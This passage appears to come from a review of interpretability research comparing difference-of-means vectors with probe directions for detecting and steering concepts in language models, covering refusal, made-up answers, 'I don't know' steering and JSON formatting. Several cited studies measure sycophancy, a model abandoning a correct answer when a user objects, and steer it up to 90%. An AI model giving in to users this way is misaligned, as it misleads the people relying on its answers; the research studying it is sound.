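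Fel and colleagues expected the filter to do badly because it points in a direction where the activations vary little. When the filter is penalised, the readout can still use the background along directions where the background varies a lot. Penalising the difference of means blocks those directions too.

Doumanoglou and colleagues follow Pahde and colleagues' advice and move activations along each concept's pattern to test which of their learned concepts influence an image classifier. They count a concept as influential only if this has a significantly different effect from moving activations along random directions.

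### When the difference of means steers badly

A difference of means includes everything that differs on average between the two sets of examples. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 questions about real and invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The difference of means separated the two kinds of question perfectly (AUC 1.000). But when they added it to the model's activations to encourage refusal, the model refused less often and made up more answers. They attribute this to differences in how the questions were constructed.

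Another explanation is that the vector represented an unfamiliar entity and that the model usually made up answers about unfamiliar entities, as it already did for about 70% of the invented ones. Detecting that an entity is unfamiliar and refusing to answer are different concepts, so a fairer test would have used the difference between refusals and made-up answers.

Attempts to make a model more accurate by adding a direction for correctness have the same problem. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven directions, including a probe's weights and the difference between successful and unsuccessful answers. These directions changed the outputs but not in the intended way, though the tests were small. To correct a wrong answer about a country's capital, a model needs the name of the right city, and a vector averaged over thousands of unrelated questions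 is unlikely to supply it.

Difference of means also fails for some ordinary concepts. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested 24 families of concepts by adding the difference in mean activation between prompts with one answer and prompts with other answers. This raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77 for continents in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but typically changed it by less than 0.01 for whether a number is odd or even. The paper attributes such failures to a mismatch between the direction that separates the examples and the directions that the model's final step converts into words.

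The examples used to compute a difference of means can matter as much as the choice of method. Fel and colleagues built several vectors for sycophancy, which they tested as the tendency to abandon a correct answer when a user objects. One vector came from paired replies that contained only the letter of the answer. Another came from replies that also included a phrase such as "You're right, I apologize for the mistake" or "I disagree". The vector from replies with phrases was the most effective, moving the share of abandoned answers as low as 0% and as high as 90% while keeping the text coherent. Those replies also differed in whether they apologised, so the vector may have worked partly through apologetic wording.

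### Where the decoding direction is better

The filter is better for detecting a concept when other properties cause correlated variation in the activations, because it can cancel that variation, as in the two-channel example. Sadeghi and Becker's AUCs show the same advantage in language models. Pahde and colleagues also recommend filters for systems that first measure a set of concepts and then predict from those measurements, because such systems depend on detecting each concept accurately.

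A filter may also be easier to transfer between models. Sadeghi and Becker connected pairs of models with linear maps fitted on neutral text. A transferred filter kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUC of the receiving model's own filter, and a transferred difference of means kept 44–93% of the steering effect. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two percentages measure different things and all the filters had AUCs close to the maximum.

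Researchers can also use the filter to decide when to steer and the pattern to do the steering. Sadeghi and Becker used a direction for "unknown" to make models say "I don't know" instead of answering trivia questions wrongly. Steering every question also made the models withhold some correct answers. When they steered only the questions that the probe flagged, the models said "I don't know" more often for the same loss of correct answers. On questions that the model had answered wrongly and inconsistently, the increase was 29 percentage points with selective steering versus 25 with steering every question in Llama, 25 versus 12 in Qwen, and 17 versus 15 in Gemma. A simpler rule based on the model's uncertainty about its first word met the researchers' criteria in Llama, where the probe failed, but not in Qwen, where the probe succeeded.

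### Steering and normal use

Even if steering with a direction works perfectly, this shows only that the model *can* respond to it. The dormant pathway in the previous section is an extreme case, because steering along the direction controlled the output through a number that is always 0 in normal operation.

Galeone and colleagues' other experiment is a milder example in a real model. Gemma 2 normally puts a line of backticks before and after JSON, a format for structured data. The researchers took the weights that the model's final step uses to score an opening brace and subtracted the weights for the backticks, which required no recorded activations. Adding the resulting direction in the last few layers removed the backticks from every answer, even though it was nearly perpendicular to the difference between activations with and without the backticks. The direction still separated the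 two cases, so the model may also use it normally. But steering would probably have worked even if the model doesn't, because the added vector directly raises the score of the brace.

Some outputs are also easy to change with almost any push. In the trivia experiment, steering towards "unknown" raised the rate of "I don't know" by 18–44 points on questions with inconsistent wrong answers, but by only 2–5 points on questions where the model repeated the same wrong answer. Stronger pushes in random directions produced the same pattern, so the difference between the two kinds of question depends more on how stable the model's answers were than on the direction. The evidence that the direction itself matters is that a random push with the same side effect raised the rate by only 1–9 points on the inconsistent questions.

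A failed attempt at steering does not prove that the model ignores the concept. Shafran and Geva found that low responsiveness reduced the effect of steering by 95%. If the context makes words about bridges very unlikely, even an accurate direction for "bridge" will have little effect. The effect also depends on where the researcher intervenes. In "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", adding the direction for green at the word "green" had a 3.2 times larger estimated effect on the answer than adding it at the end. The output was more than three times as sensitive to changes at the end, but the direction was poorly aligned there.

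To test whether a model normally uses a concept, researchers must change what is already in the activation, either by removing the concept or by replacing its value with one from another real input. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removed directions that predicted when a model would give in and change its answer, using one direction from each of three models. Removing the directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect on behaviour, even though the one that scored 0.632 predicted changed answers significantly better than chance. Removing the direction that scored 0.778 reduced the number of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Three directions from different models are not enough to establish a threshold score above which removal affects behaviour. However, the reduction is evidence that the third model normally relied on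 its direction to some extent, which successful steering could not have shown.
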